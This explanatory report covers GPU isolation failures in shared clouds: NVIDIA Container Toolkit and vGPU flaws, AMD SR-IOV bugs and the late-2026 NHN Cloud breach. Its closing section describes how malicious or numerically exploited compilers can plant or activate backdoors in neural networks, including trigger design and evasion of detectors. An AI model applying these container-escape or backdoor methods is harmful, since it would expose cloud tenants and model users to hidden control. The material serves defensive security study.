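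The counters can also carry over counts from one program to the next, because the driver resets them when a program starts on an idle GPU but not when one ends while others are still running. A spy could bring a counter close to 256, let the victim run, and then see how many more accesses it takes to move the page. Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimate that this would reveal the victim's number of accesses to within 5%. Resetting the counters more often would not stop two tenants from competing for them at the same time. The researchers therefore propose giving each partition its own counters, which would require new hardware, and separating the driver's work for each partition.

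## Why have containers failed to isolate GPU workloads?

Containers have failed to isolate GPU workloads in two places. The first is setup, when software with root privileges on the host must process files that a possibly hostile customer chose in order to give the container a GPU. NVIDIA's software for this has repeatedly mishandled those files. The second is the kernel driver, which a running container shares with every other container on the machine.

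### How a GPU gets into a container

To run PyTorch on an NVIDIA card, a container needs the card's device files and the user-space half of the driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies both. The image can't reliably include its own copy of the user-space half because that half must match the kernel half on the host.

Docker, a popular program for running containers, uses a lower-level program called runc to create each container. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how the toolkit wraps runc and adds a hook, a program that runs after runc creates the container but before the container starts. The hook reads the container's settings, including which GPUs to provide, and mounts the necessary files, making them appear inside the container.

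The hook runs on the host. Wiz, a cloud-security company, points out that it runs before many of the container's restrictions take effect and works in a file system whose contents the image's creator chose. If a misleading path sends the hook to the wrong place, it acts there with the host's privileges.

Clusters often get the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs GPU software on many machines at once, so flaws in the toolkit usually affect the Operator too.

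### A check that the toolkit itself undid

Wiz found CVE-2024-0132 in a compatibility feature for images that contain newer CUDA libraries than the host's driver came with. The toolkit mounted these libraries from one folder of the container to another, so both paths should have been inside the container. Because a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, could lead outside it, the toolkit checked where every path led before mounting anything.

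But the toolkit then made the mounts one after another, and each mount can change where a later path leads. Wiz built an image in which the first mount replaced the contents of the libraries' folder. The second entry, an ordinary file during the check, was now a link to the root of the host's file system. The toolkit followed the link and gave the container access to all of the host's files.

NVIDIA classifies this as a time-of-check to time-of-use race, but the attacker doesn't have to win a race in the usual sense because the toolkit's own first mount makes the change.

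The container could only read the host's files, but it could still use the host's sockets, which let programs on the same machine communicate. Wiz used the socket that accepts Docker commands to start a second container with full privileges, which could write anywhere on the host.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* reports a severity of 9 out of 10 and notes that the default configuration was vulnerable. NVIDIA published its bulletin and a fixed version, 1.16.2, on 26 September 2024.

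*Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments* (Apostol, 2024) takes its 35% estimate from Wiz, which found the flaw and sells a product that looks for such flaws. The share of environments that an outsider could have attacked was probably smaller, because a vulnerable toolkit is dangerous mainly where it runs untrusted images.

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz used the flaw to attack two live services that ran customers' containers on shared machines. Each escape gave access to one host, where Wiz found credentials for other systems. At Replicate, which hosts AI models, Wiz uploaded a model in a malicious container, escaped to the host and found the password to a central database. The database held the queue of requests for other customers' models, including private ones, so an attacker could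 have read or interfered with prompts and answers. At DigitalOcean, the host's files included credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which could be used to reach customers' secrets, source code and models.

### The repair, the bypass and the replacement

In version 1.16.2, the toolkit began to skip links and folders when it mounted libraries. But Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, reported that Lei Wang of Huawei could get around the new check using a shared volume, a folder that several containers can use at once. Something outside the new container can change this folder while the toolkit is working, so the flaw is a true race condition. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also reported that the first fix was incomplete, and according to Wiz, NVIDIA's own security team had noticed too.

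MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) scores the bypass 8.3 and rates it as hard to carry out. This time NVIDIA removed the risky step instead of adding another check. From version 1.17.4, the toolkit no longer mounts the image's compatibility libraries by default. Administrators can turn the old behaviour back on, but doing so restores the flaw.

Some applications needed those libraries. About two weeks after NVIDIA disclosed the bypass, Lezar (2025), in *Add CUDA forward compatibility hook*, proposed a hook that only writes a configuration file inside the container. Lezar correctly noted that the hook did not have the weakness behind the two earlier flaws, because it mounts nothing. The project accepted the change the next day and released it in version 1.17.5.

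### NVIDIAScape

The new hook had a different weakness. A container image can set environment variables, which are named settings that programs receive when they start. These should matter only inside the container, but this type of hook inherits them unless someone configures it not to, as Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library before it does anything else. Because the hook started in the container's top folder, an attacker could use this variable to make it load a library from the image and run the attacker's code as root on the host.

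This flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a CVSS score of 9.0. An attacker does not need to corrupt memory, win a race or guess an address, and Wiz built its image from a three-line Dockerfile. The attacker only has to get a host with a vulnerable toolkit to run the image with the NVIDIA runtime and the hook enabled. The host does not have to be reachable from the internet.

*Understanding the NVIDIAScape (CVE‑2025‑23266) Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (Ashur and Hassan, 2025) describes readers' AI workloads as "most likely safe" because the attack requires several specific conditions. This is reasonable for a company that builds all its own images, but a service that runs customers' images on shared GPUs routinely meets those conditions.

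Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for working exploits. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the details two days later. Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 are vulnerable, and version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw. Administrators who can't update can turn off the hook with the `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook` setting, but they lose the compatibility feature.

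Wiz lists GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.1 as vulnerable, while GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists them only up to 25.3.0. The lower number is probably right, since Wiz's instructions for manually installing the fixed toolkit are for Operator versions before 25.3.1. GCVE's entry also includes an assessment from CISA, which recorded no exploitation in July 2025.

The toolkit can also work through the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing which devices and files a container should get. CDI bypasses the code behind the first two flaws, so neither affected its users. In toolkit releases before 1.17.5, however, only CDI users were vulnerable to NVIDIAScape.

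### The same kind of mistake in 2026

NVIDIA made CDI the default in version 1.18.0 and deprecated the older mode, which retired some of the code that had caused trouble. But on 1 July 2026 it disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use race. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), the flaw affects the toolkit up to 1.19.0 and the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1. An attacker needs only low privileges and no help from another user.

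| Flaw | Cause | Score | Vulnerable toolkit versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit's own mounts change a path after the check | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | A shared folder changes after the check | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | A hook on the host inherits the image's environment variables | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7; before 1.17.5, only with CDI | 1.17.8 |
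| CVE-2026-24260 | A check-then-use race, with no public details | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* confirms that 1.19.1 contains the fix and offers no workaround for anyone who can't install it. An administrator could easily miss this update because NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 1.19.1 list fixes for graphics libraries and start-up services but no security fix. The notes for 1.17.8, which fixed NVIDIAScape, don't mention a security fix either. In November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* still advised users to wait for an official fix, though it had found no reports of exploitation.

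huntr's *nvidia-container-toolkit*, a bug-bounty page, lists several unconfirmed reports from 2026 of container escapes, two of them through CDI hooks that follow links. One of those two is marked as a duplicate, which usually means someone had already reported the same problem.

In each of the three bugs that researchers have explained, a program on the host trusted something that the image's creator could control. Every new convenience feature in the toolkit adds another chance to make this mistake, and NVIDIAScape came from a feature that NVIDIA had just rewritten for security.

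### What a perfect toolkit would not fix

Wiz concluded from these findings that containers are "not a strong security barrier" and that services with many tenants need at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, and the toolkit's poor security record could improve. The kernel driver is a better argument for the conclusion, because even a flawless toolkit would give the container access to the driver's device files. A program inside could then try the kinds of driver exploit that Quarkslab and others have demonstrated.

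Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* adds that many clusters load NVIDIA's kernel modules on every machine, including those that never run a GPU job. The complaint is sensible, although Edera sells a rival form of isolation and wrongly describes the whole stack as closed source. Operators can avoid the problem by installing the driver only on machines that have a GPU.

NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, announced on 6 December 2026 that intruders had exploited NVIDIA GPU driver flaws to breach containers there. *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the first attempt was on 29 November, and that NHN Cloud found signs of outside communication from customers' machines on a compromised hypervisor. *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports malicious code on some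 hypervisors. NHN Cloud had not confirmed any theft of personal data.

NHN Cloud did not identify the flaws. The order of events in its account is also puzzling, because a driver flaw normally helps an attacker get out of a container, not into one. It is also unclear how the intruders reached the hypervisors. They had compromised a management tool too, so they may have used its access and never broken out of a virtual machine. The incident supports the case against relying on containers alone, but it also gives reason to doubt that putting a hypervisor behind them is enough.

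A container is still a reasonable way to limit accidents for a company that runs its own code on its own machines. Its main worry would be a malicious image from a public collection, and it can control which images it uses. Wiz's advice is right for a business that rents out GPUs, because that business cannot control which images its customers run.

### gVisor's narrower door

One alternative is gVisor, a sandbox that forwards only listed ioctls to NVIDIA's driver. Its developers compiled the list by running many GPU programs and recording which ioctls they needed. By default, gVisor permits only computing and basic management functions. An operator can add graphics and video, which exposes more of the driver.

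How much gVisor helps depends on the flaw. Exploiting the GEM_CHANGE_HANDLE race requires a render node, which gVisor does not expose, so that attack should fail. Quarkslab's attack went through the Unified Virtual Memory module, whose device file gVisor does expose, so its success would depend on whether gVisor allows the particular requests it used.

gVisor also works only with driver versions that its developers have prepared for, so when NVIDIA ships an urgent fix, an operator may have to wait for gVisor to support it. And gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design proposal, explicitly ruled out any extra isolation between GPU workloads beyond what the driver and hardware provide. The sandbox does nothing about leftover data on the card or bit flips in its memory.

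gVisor does not remove NVIDIA's toolkit either. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend gVisor as a safer kind of container, but Wiz had already confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could mount the host's files inside a gVisor sandbox too, because the toolkit runs on the host. The attack's last step, through Docker's socket, needed changes on some Linux distributions. Google's Kubernetes service runs gVisor with different GPU tools, so flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit should not affect it.

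### A virtual machine around the container

The stronger alternative is to run each customer's containers inside a small virtual machine, as the open-source project Kata Containers does. If the virtual machine receives a whole GPU, the toolkit and the kernel driver can both run inside it. A customer who exploits either one then gains control of a virtual machine that holds only their own work, and needs a separate flaw to reach anyone else.

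gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* argues that virtual machines start more slowly and waste memory, because each has to boot a kernel of its own. This matters for a service that runs thousands of short jobs. It matters much less for a model server that takes minutes to load its weights and then keeps the GPU for days.

Small virtual machines have had serious flaws as well. Docker Sandboxes, which use them to isolate AI agents, share a working folder between the guest and the host, and Docker (2026) lists GPU passthrough among their settings. In September 2026 Docker fixed two flaws that let a malicious guest use symbolic links to reach outside the shared folder. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports scores of 9.4 and 8.7 on the newer CVSS 4.0 scale. The first flaw was in the host's file-sharing software on macOS, and the second was in the relay that connects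 guest programs to sockets on the host. As with the toolkit, a program on the host followed a link that the untrusted side had planted. Docker advised users who couldn't update to give the sandbox a copy of the files and not to share any writable folders.

Other flaws are in the Linux kernel itself. One, called PwnEscape, let a guest read the host's memory in live sandboxes run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Researchers ran their own code on the host only in laboratory tests, but reading memory may be enough to steal another customer's keys.

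## Do virtual machines keep GPU tenants apart?

Virtual machines generally keep GPU tenants apart better than containers do, but how much better depends on how each virtual machine gets its GPU. Customers control the kernel in their own virtual machines, so they can replace the GPU driver with a modified one that sends any requests they choose. The separation therefore depends on the hardware and on the code outside the virtual machine that handles those requests.

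### Handing over the whole card

The simplest method is pass-through, which gives one virtual machine the whole card. The host detaches its own driver and maps the card's registers into the guest, whose driver operates the hardware directly. The IOMMU lets the card access only that guest's memory.

The host doesn't need a GPU driver for this, so a hostile guest can't attack one there. The guest can still reach VFIO, the part of Linux that hands devices to virtual machines, and the hypervisor code that handles the few parts of the card the guest may not control directly, such as its configuration settings. Both are far smaller than a GPU driver, and more people have reason to examine them because they also serve network cards and disks.

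Pass-through also removes most of the danger of attacks such as GPUBreach, because the kernel driver they corrupt runs in the attacker's own guest, where the attacker is already root. Any bits they flip on the card are in the attacker's own data.

The remaining risk arises when the card passes from one customer to the next. The provider has to clear the card's memory and make sure that nobody has altered its firmware. Pass-through is also expensive for small jobs, because a customer who needs a tenth of a card has to rent all of it.

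### Splitting one card

NVIDIA's vGPU software divides a card among several virtual machines, or guests. Each gets a fixed share of the GPU's memory, and they usually take turns using the compute units. A guest submits ordinary work straight to the card, because going through the host would be slow. But it can't set up its own memory mappings or queues, since it could then map another guest's memory. Instead, its driver sends requests to the vGPU manager on the host, which checks them and carries them out.

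A hostile guest can craft those messages to attack any code in the manager that interprets them, and possibly the host's kernel driver, which carries out much of the work. The manager is in much the same position as a kernel driver that receives ioctls from an untrusted program, except that the untrusted side is an entire operating system.

Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV) moves more of the separation between guests into hardware. A card with SR-IOV appears to the host as one physical function, which controls the whole card, and several virtual functions, each with its own registers. The host gives each guest one virtual function. Each virtual function's memory requests carry its own ID, so the IOMMU can restrict the function to its guest's memory.

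AMD divides its data-centre cards this way. Its host driver, GIM, controls the physical function, creates the virtual ones and answers requests from guests. A hostile guest can reach the GIM code that handles those requests, the firmware on the card, and any register that the hardware fails to keep private. NVIDIA's newer cards also have virtual functions, but the vGPU manager still handles the guests' requests.

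NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a card into up to seven partitions, each with its own compute units and share of the memory and cache. Neighbours then compete for much less hardware, although Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the partitions of one GPU still shared its access counters. MIG does not by itself connect a partition to a virtual machine, so operators who split a card between guests this way combine it with vGPU. A guest with its own partition can therefore attack the same vGPU manager as a guest that takes turns on the GPU.

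### Flaws in NVIDIA's vGPU manager

CVE-2025-23284 let a malicious guest cause a stack buffer overflow in the vGPU manager (GCVE, 2025). Such an overflow can overwrite a return address, and NVIDIA lists code execution as one possible result. The code would run on the host, in software that also handles other customers' guests.

NVIDIA scored this flaw 7.8, which looks too low. The company assumed that the damage stays within the security boundary where the flaw is, but the vGPU manager is meant to isolate guests from the host and each other. AMD gave one of its own guest-to-host flaws the same ratings on every other measure but counted the crossed boundary, which raised the score to 8.8.

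In May 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another memory error in the manager. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24200 (GCVE-0-2026-24200)* (2026) describes a use-after-free of stack memory, similar to the mistake that Quarkslab exploited in the ordinary driver. NVIDIA rated it hard to exploit and scored it 7.0. The description refers only to "an attacker". This is most likely a guest, since the manager exists to serve guests, but it could also be someone with an ordinary account on the host.

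The flaw affected the manager on XenServer, VMware vSphere, Red Hat and Ubuntu Linux, Windows Server and Azure Local. These systems use several hypervisors, so an operator could not have avoided the flaw by switching from one to another. CISA assessed both flaws within days of their publication and had recorded no exploitation of either at that point.

It is surprisingly hard to work out from the public entries which driver branches are safe:

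- For CVE-2025-23284, the entry gives only "R570", the name of a whole branch, so a scanner can't use it to distinguish a repaired R570 driver from a vulnerable one.
- For CVE-2026-24200, the entry covers vGPU releases 16, 19 and 20. On Linux it puts the label for release 20 beside a driver version from release 19, and the label for 19 beside a version from 16. Someone probably shifted the rows by one.
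- The same entry leaves out releases 17 and 18, and it treats anything unlisted as unaffected. Those releases may not have the flaw, or NVIDIA may have stopped supporting them. An operator who still runs one should not assume that it is safe or that a fix will come.

NVIDIA disclosed a more serious problem on 30 September 2026, in a bulletin covering 114 flaws. Security NEXT reports that one of them, in the vGPU software, was critical, and the outlet's index identifies it as CVE-2026-47574. Of the 98 flaws in the display driver, 63 were rated high and 35 medium. Operators who split cards with vGPU therefore had more reason to patch quickly than those who ran only the ordinary driver.

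Even without a technical description, the critical rating suggests how easily attackers can reach this flaw. Under CVSS 3.1, which NVIDIA used for the two earlier flaws, an attack that needs local access and an ordinary account can score at most 8.8, just below critical, even if it crosses a security boundary. If NVIDIA used the same version again, it must have judged this flaw easier to reach than that, for instance over a network.

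### AMD's video engine

SR-IOV relies less on host software to separate guests, but it works only if the card isolates each guest's use of every shared component. AMD's accelerators include a video engine that decodes video and JPEG images, which is useful for feeding pictures to a model. In CVE-2024-36312, the card failed to protect a register that controls this engine's use of memory. According to AMD, a malicious guest could write to the register and then read or change the physical memory of the host and other guests.

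A guest that can do this has bypassed the isolation that the virtual machine is meant to provide. The flaw also looks easier to exploit than NVIDIA's overflow, since the attacker doesn't need to corrupt a program or take over its execution, and AMD rated the attack as low in complexity. AMD has not explained why the IOMMU did not stop the access. The flaw affected the MI300A and MI300X, which AMD sells for large AI workloads. A neighbour could use the video engine to reach the memory of a tenant who only runs language models and may never use the engine.

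In May 2026, AMD disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2024-36323. The video engine has several JPEG cores, which the host can assign to different guests. One guest could access the registers of another guest's cores and possibly read or change that guest's data. The description also covers access between two processes, so tenants without virtual machines may have been exposed too.

| Flaw | Cause | Possible effect | Fix released | Disclosed |
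|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36312 | A guest can write to a control register of the video engine | Access to the memory of the host and other guests | December 2024 | August 2025 |
| CVE-2024-36323 | A guest can reach the registers of another guest's JPEG cores | Access to that guest's data | December 2024 | May 2026 |
| CVE-2024-36346 | Power-management firmware does not check a guest's input | The GPU resets | September to November 2024 | August 2025 |
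| CVE-2024-36332 | A guest can reach registers that belong to a neighbour | The host restarts | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0427 | Firmware does not clean up shared registers | One guest can access them from another | June 2025 | May 2026 |
| CVE-2025-54517 | The virtualization driver writes past the end of a buffer | A local user gains privileges | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| CVE-2025-52532 | Two calls to the virtualization driver race | Denial of service | September 2025 | May 2026 |

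The dates of the fixes are for AMD's Instinct accelerators, except for CVE-2024-36332, which AMD lists only for the Radeon PRO V710.

AMD disclosed the JPEG-core flaw 17 months after it released the fix. In that time, many customers who had not heard of the flaw could have fallen behind on updates. AMD's own staff found the flaw, so AMD probably faced no outside deadline like the one Quarkslab set for NVIDIA.

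AMD's scores for some of these flaws may also be too low for public clouds, because they treat the need for administrator access inside a guest as an obstacle to attackers. It would be a real obstacle in a company where staff use virtual machines that someone else manages, but every public-cloud customer is the administrator of their own guest. CVE-2026-0427 scored only 4.6 partly because of this requirement, which also lowered the score of CVE-2024-36346, a flaw that lets one tenant interrupt the work of everyone on the card.

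### Two errors in AMD's virtualization driver

The last two flaws in the table are in the virtualization driver on the host. In CVE-2025-52532, the ioctl handler kept the current command in a variable that all callers shared, without a lock. One call could therefore replace the command while the driver was still processing another. This could cause a heap overflow, presumably because the driver then used the size from one command with the buffer for another.

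AMD gave this race a severity score of 2.0 and expects it to cause a denial of service at most. Heap overflows in kernel code often allow more than a crash, and AMD scored an earlier one in its GPU driver at 8.8. The attacker may have too little control over this overflow to do more than cause a crash, but AMD's short description doesn't establish that.

CVE-2025-54517 is an out-of-bounds write in the handler for one diagnostic command. AMD scored it 8.5 because a local user could exploit it to gain privileges. Maher Azzouzi reported both flaws, and GIM 8.4 fixes them on Instinct accelerators. Owners of the Radeon PRO V520, V620 and V710 have to contact AMD for a fix.

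Neither description mentions a guest virtual machine. A program inside a virtual machine sends its ioctls to the guest's own kernel, so a tenant probably can't trigger these errors directly. They would be more useful to an attacker who already has a limited account on the host, for instance after breaking into a monitoring tool. This makes them less urgent for a cloud company than the two video-engine flaws.

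### The breach at NHN Cloud

The NHN Cloud breach of late 2026 reached hypervisors on a live service. The company's Gwangju data centre opened in October 2023, according to a brief by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* that the first recorded attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. NHN Cloud confirmed unauthorised access and malicious software on 5 December and told its customers the next day.

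The company blocked the attackers' network addresses, isolated the machines they had used and withdrew access rights that it believed had leaked. According to ThreatRoundup, it also switched off the API of a management tool that the attackers had compromised, and restored API access in all its regions on the morning of 7 December. According to KBY Technologies, the company also installed security patches, replaced credentials, reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and opened a channel for compensation claims.

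NHN Cloud also gave customers two outside addresses to look for in their network logs. KBY Technologies warns that a customer who finds no match isn't necessarily safe, because the attackers may have used other machines.

An attack on 4 December flooded another NHN Cloud region with traffic and disrupted its API. The company has not linked the two events.

For the first two days, NHN Cloud said it had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Then, on 8 December, NHN Payco, a digital-wallet company in the same group, announced that attackers had taken data on about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026) reports that Payco had detected the breach on 6 December. The data included some resident registration numbers, South Korea's national identity numbers, and photographs of identity documents. Payco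 said that important information was encrypted and that the attackers had not obtained the decryption keys.

*NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* (차, 2026), an article in the newspaper Herald Business, connects the two announcements. It reports that NHN Cloud now believes the breach spread from Gwangju to its data centre in Pangyo and that this led to the Payco leak. The stolen data also included names, telephone numbers and account numbers.

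### How did the attackers reach the hypervisors?

NHN Cloud blames NVIDIA driver flaws for the breach but has not named them or given a driver version. ThreatRoundup lists five display-driver flaws from NVIDIA's September bulletin as background and states that any link to the breach is unknown. No report connects the breach to the vGPU manager flaws either. It is unclear whether the attackers used a new flaw or a known one whose fix NHN Cloud had not yet installed.

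Reports of the route also differ. ThreatRoundup and Antipov describe an attack that reached containers before the hypervisor, while 钛媒体, relying on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the attackers used the driver flaws to break into the hypervisor itself. At least three explanations fit what NHN Cloud has disclosed:

- The containers may have run directly on machines that also hosted virtual machines. On Linux, the usual hypervisor is part of the host's kernel, so one flaw in the host's GPU driver could have given the attackers control of everything on the machine. They would not have needed to escape from a virtual machine.
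- The containers may have run inside virtual machines. The attackers would then have needed a second flaw to get out, perhaps in whatever software shared out the GPU.
- The attackers may have found credentials and logged in to the hypervisors with an administrator's rights.

There is some evidence that the attacker used administrator rights. The Yonhap news agency report *NHN페이코 해킹에 개인정보 570만건 유출…"결제정보는 미포함"(종합)* (이, 2026) states that the attacker seized administrator rights over computing infrastructure and then installed malware. NHN Cloud's decisions to withdraw leaked access rights and disable a management tool also fit this explanation.

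The spread to Pangyo is further evidence. A flaw in a GPU driver can give an attacker control of the machine that runs the driver, but not access to a data centre in another city. The attackers needed a network connection to Pangyo and, most likely, credentials that worked at both sites. Wiz had found a similar weakness at DigitalOcean, where one host held credentials for a whole cluster.

If this is right, better separation on the GPU might have stopped the attackers in Gwangju but would not have protected Payco once they had those rights. An administrator of a hypervisor can normally read the memory and disks of every virtual machine on it, with or without a GPU, though confidential computing aims to prevent this.

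차 also mentions two other possible factors, for which there is less evidence. The attackers may have used ARTEX, an AI tool for testing whether systems can be broken into, but this is only a suggestion so far. The second factor is NHN Cloud's security budget, which fell from 4.5% of revenue in 2023 to 3.01% last year. Revenue grew by more than half, so the budget itself rose slightly, from about 6.4 billion to 6.5 billion won. The company still spent a larger share of its revenue on security than either of its two main domestic rivals, Naver Cloud and KT Cloud.

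Even without knowing which flaw the attackers used, a provider can reduce the danger by running customers' containers on different physical machines from other customers' virtual machines, so that a flaw in a shared kernel does not expose both. It can also limit the credentials on a GPU host to that host. KBY Technologies recommends that customers ask the provider in writing how it isolates tenants from the driver and how quickly it installs driver updates. Customers also need to know whether their virtual machine receives a whole card, because under pass-through the GPU driver is in their own guest and they have to update it themselves.

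## Can a compiler put a backdoor into a clean model?

A malicious compiler can put a backdoor into any model it compiles. An honest compiler can't add one to a clean model, but it can activate a backdoor that an attacker has hidden in the weights and that tests of the uncompiled model don't reveal. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. For example, an image classifier might work normally on other pictures but answer "speed limit" for any picture with a certain patch in the corner.

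These attacks give the attacker control over the model's answers but not over the machine, unlike a memory error in the compiler itself.

### From a model to machine code

An AI compiler works from a graph of the model's operations, whose connections show which results each operation uses. It stores the graph in an intermediate representation, a format between the programmer's Python code and the hardware's instructions.

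At this stage the compiler makes changes that help on any hardware. One is operator fusion, which combines several operations into a single GPU program. Without fusion, one GPU program would write its result to memory and the next would read it back.

The compiler then translates the graph into a more detailed representation that specifies memory use and what runs in parallel, and finally into code for a particular processor or GPU.

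### A malicious compiler

In an early demonstration, *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues modified the open-source compiler TVM. Their version adds a few operations to the model's graph just before translating the graph into more detailed code. These operations check each input for the trigger and, if they find it, replace the model's output with one the attacker chose.

Inspecting the training data or the weights can't reveal this backdoor, because it doesn't exist until compilation and leaves the weights unchanged. Testing the finished model doesn't help either unless a test input happens to contain the trigger, which is very unlikely. In text, the trigger is a pattern of spacing between repeated words, such as the number of tokens between one "and" and the next. Clifford and colleagues used seven "and"s with gaps of up to nine tokens, and the specific pattern they chose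 does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. They count 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns, and a determined defender who knew the scheme might be able to try them all. Trying every possibility would be impossible for the image version, where the trigger is a barely visible change to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and there are 2³⁰⁰ possibilities.

In their tests, the backdoor worked every time and had no effect on clean inputs. This is unsurprising because simple program logic checks for the trigger, whereas most backdoors rely on a trained network to recognise it.

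A defender can look for the extra operations in the compiled program. Clifford and colleagues decompiled an infected copy of BERT, a small language model, and found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. The names of three added functions were a clue, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove the names. The researchers think a defender would have to know in advance exactly what to look for.

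The victim might download a model that someone else has compiled, or install a compiler without checking its source code. An attacker might also contribute malicious code to an honest compiler project. Clifford and colleagues consider this realistic because a malicious dependency had already got into PyTorch. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, gave a similar warning about ordinary compilers in 1984.

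A malicious compiler could also steal files from the machine it runs on. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker when the finished model will run on other devices, such as customers' phones.

### Why an honest compiler changes the numbers

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has about seven. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Take *a* = 100,000,000, *b* = −100,000,000 and *c* = 1:

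- (*a* + *b*) + *c* = 0 + 1 = 1
- *a* + (*b* + *c*) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, *b* + *c* should be −99,999,999. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are eight apart, so the computer rounds the result to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

Compilers change the order of operations to save time. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which TVM fuses two operations. The original model computes ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, and the compiled one computes 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but they round at different points.

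Chen and colleagues define three ways a compiled model *C* could be equivalent to the original model *M*. Both models score each possible label, and "argmax" means the label with the highest score.

1. **Semantic equivalence:** *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input *x*. All the scores are identical.
2. **Decision equivalence:** argmax *M*(*x*) = argmax *C*(*x*) for every possible input *x*. The scores may differ, but the label is always the same.
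3. **Observable decision equivalence:** argmax *M*(*x*) = argmax *C*(*x*) for every *x* in a finite sample. The label is the same on every input that someone has tested.

They compiled three image models with three compilers (PyTorch's `torch.compile`, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and compared the compiled versions with the originals on 100 random inputs. None of the 18 combinations met the first definition, and all met the third. No test can establish that a compiled model meets the second, because there are too many possible inputs. A compiled model can therefore pass every test and still label an untested input differently from the original.

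Chen and colleagues report that the largest differences in score were between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The lower figures look doubtful, since 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The paper's table lists logarithms, and if these are natural rather than base 10, the differences were between about 0.00001 and 0.002. Either way, they changed no labels in the test.

### Turning a small difference into a different decision

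Neural networks contain many thresholds, called activation functions, which can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose a neuron adds *a*, *b* and *c* from the example above, subtracts 0.5, and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With the first order of addition it passes on 0.5. With the second it gets −0.5 and passes on 0. If the next layer multiplies this by 10 to get the score for "speed limit", the score is 5 in the first version and 0 in the second. If the score for "stop sign" is 3 in both, the two versions give different labels, although they have the same weights and input.

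Real differences are much smaller, so the attacker has to place the threshold very precisely. Chen and colleagues split the model at its first activation layer, so that *M*(*x*) = *M*₂(*M*₁(*x*)), and prepare it in three steps:

1. They optimise the trigger, a small patch in the image, until it makes the outputs of *M*₁ larger than clean images do.
2. They run clean and triggered images through *M*₁ and its compiled version, and look for a threshold that, in most cases, only triggered images in the compiled version exceed. They build this threshold into the model's weights.
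3. They retrain *M*₂ to give the attacker's label when the values exceed the threshold and the correct label otherwise.

| Version of the model | Clean image | Image with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompiled | Below the threshold, correct label | Just below the threshold, correct label |
| Compiled | Below the threshold, correct label | Just above the threshold, attacker's label |

Compiled programs often lack the functions needed for training. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the uncompiled *M*₂. This works because the compiled version behaves almost identically on the same input.

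When either the first or second step was left out, the model gave the attacker's label for about 66% of triggered images both before and after compilation, so the backdoor was an ordinary one that didn't depend on the compiler.

### Results on six models

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six image classifiers, with the same three compilers and two hardware platforms as before. After compilation, the models gave the attacker's label to between 96.6% and 100% of triggered images. Before compilation, the rate was close to chance, about 10% for models with ten classes and 1% or 2% for the others. The compiled and uncompiled versions gave the same label to at least 99.9% of clean images.

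The preparation reduced accuracy, from 93.0% to 90.1% on one model, but a victim who has only the attacker's copy can't compare the two figures.

Chen and colleagues also scanned the uncompiled models with four backdoor detectors: Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP. The models scored much the same as clean models, while models with a conventional backdoor scored worse. This is a fair test of what a careful user would find by scanning a downloaded model. But they do not report scanning the compiled models, so the result doesn't show that the detectors would miss an active backdoor.

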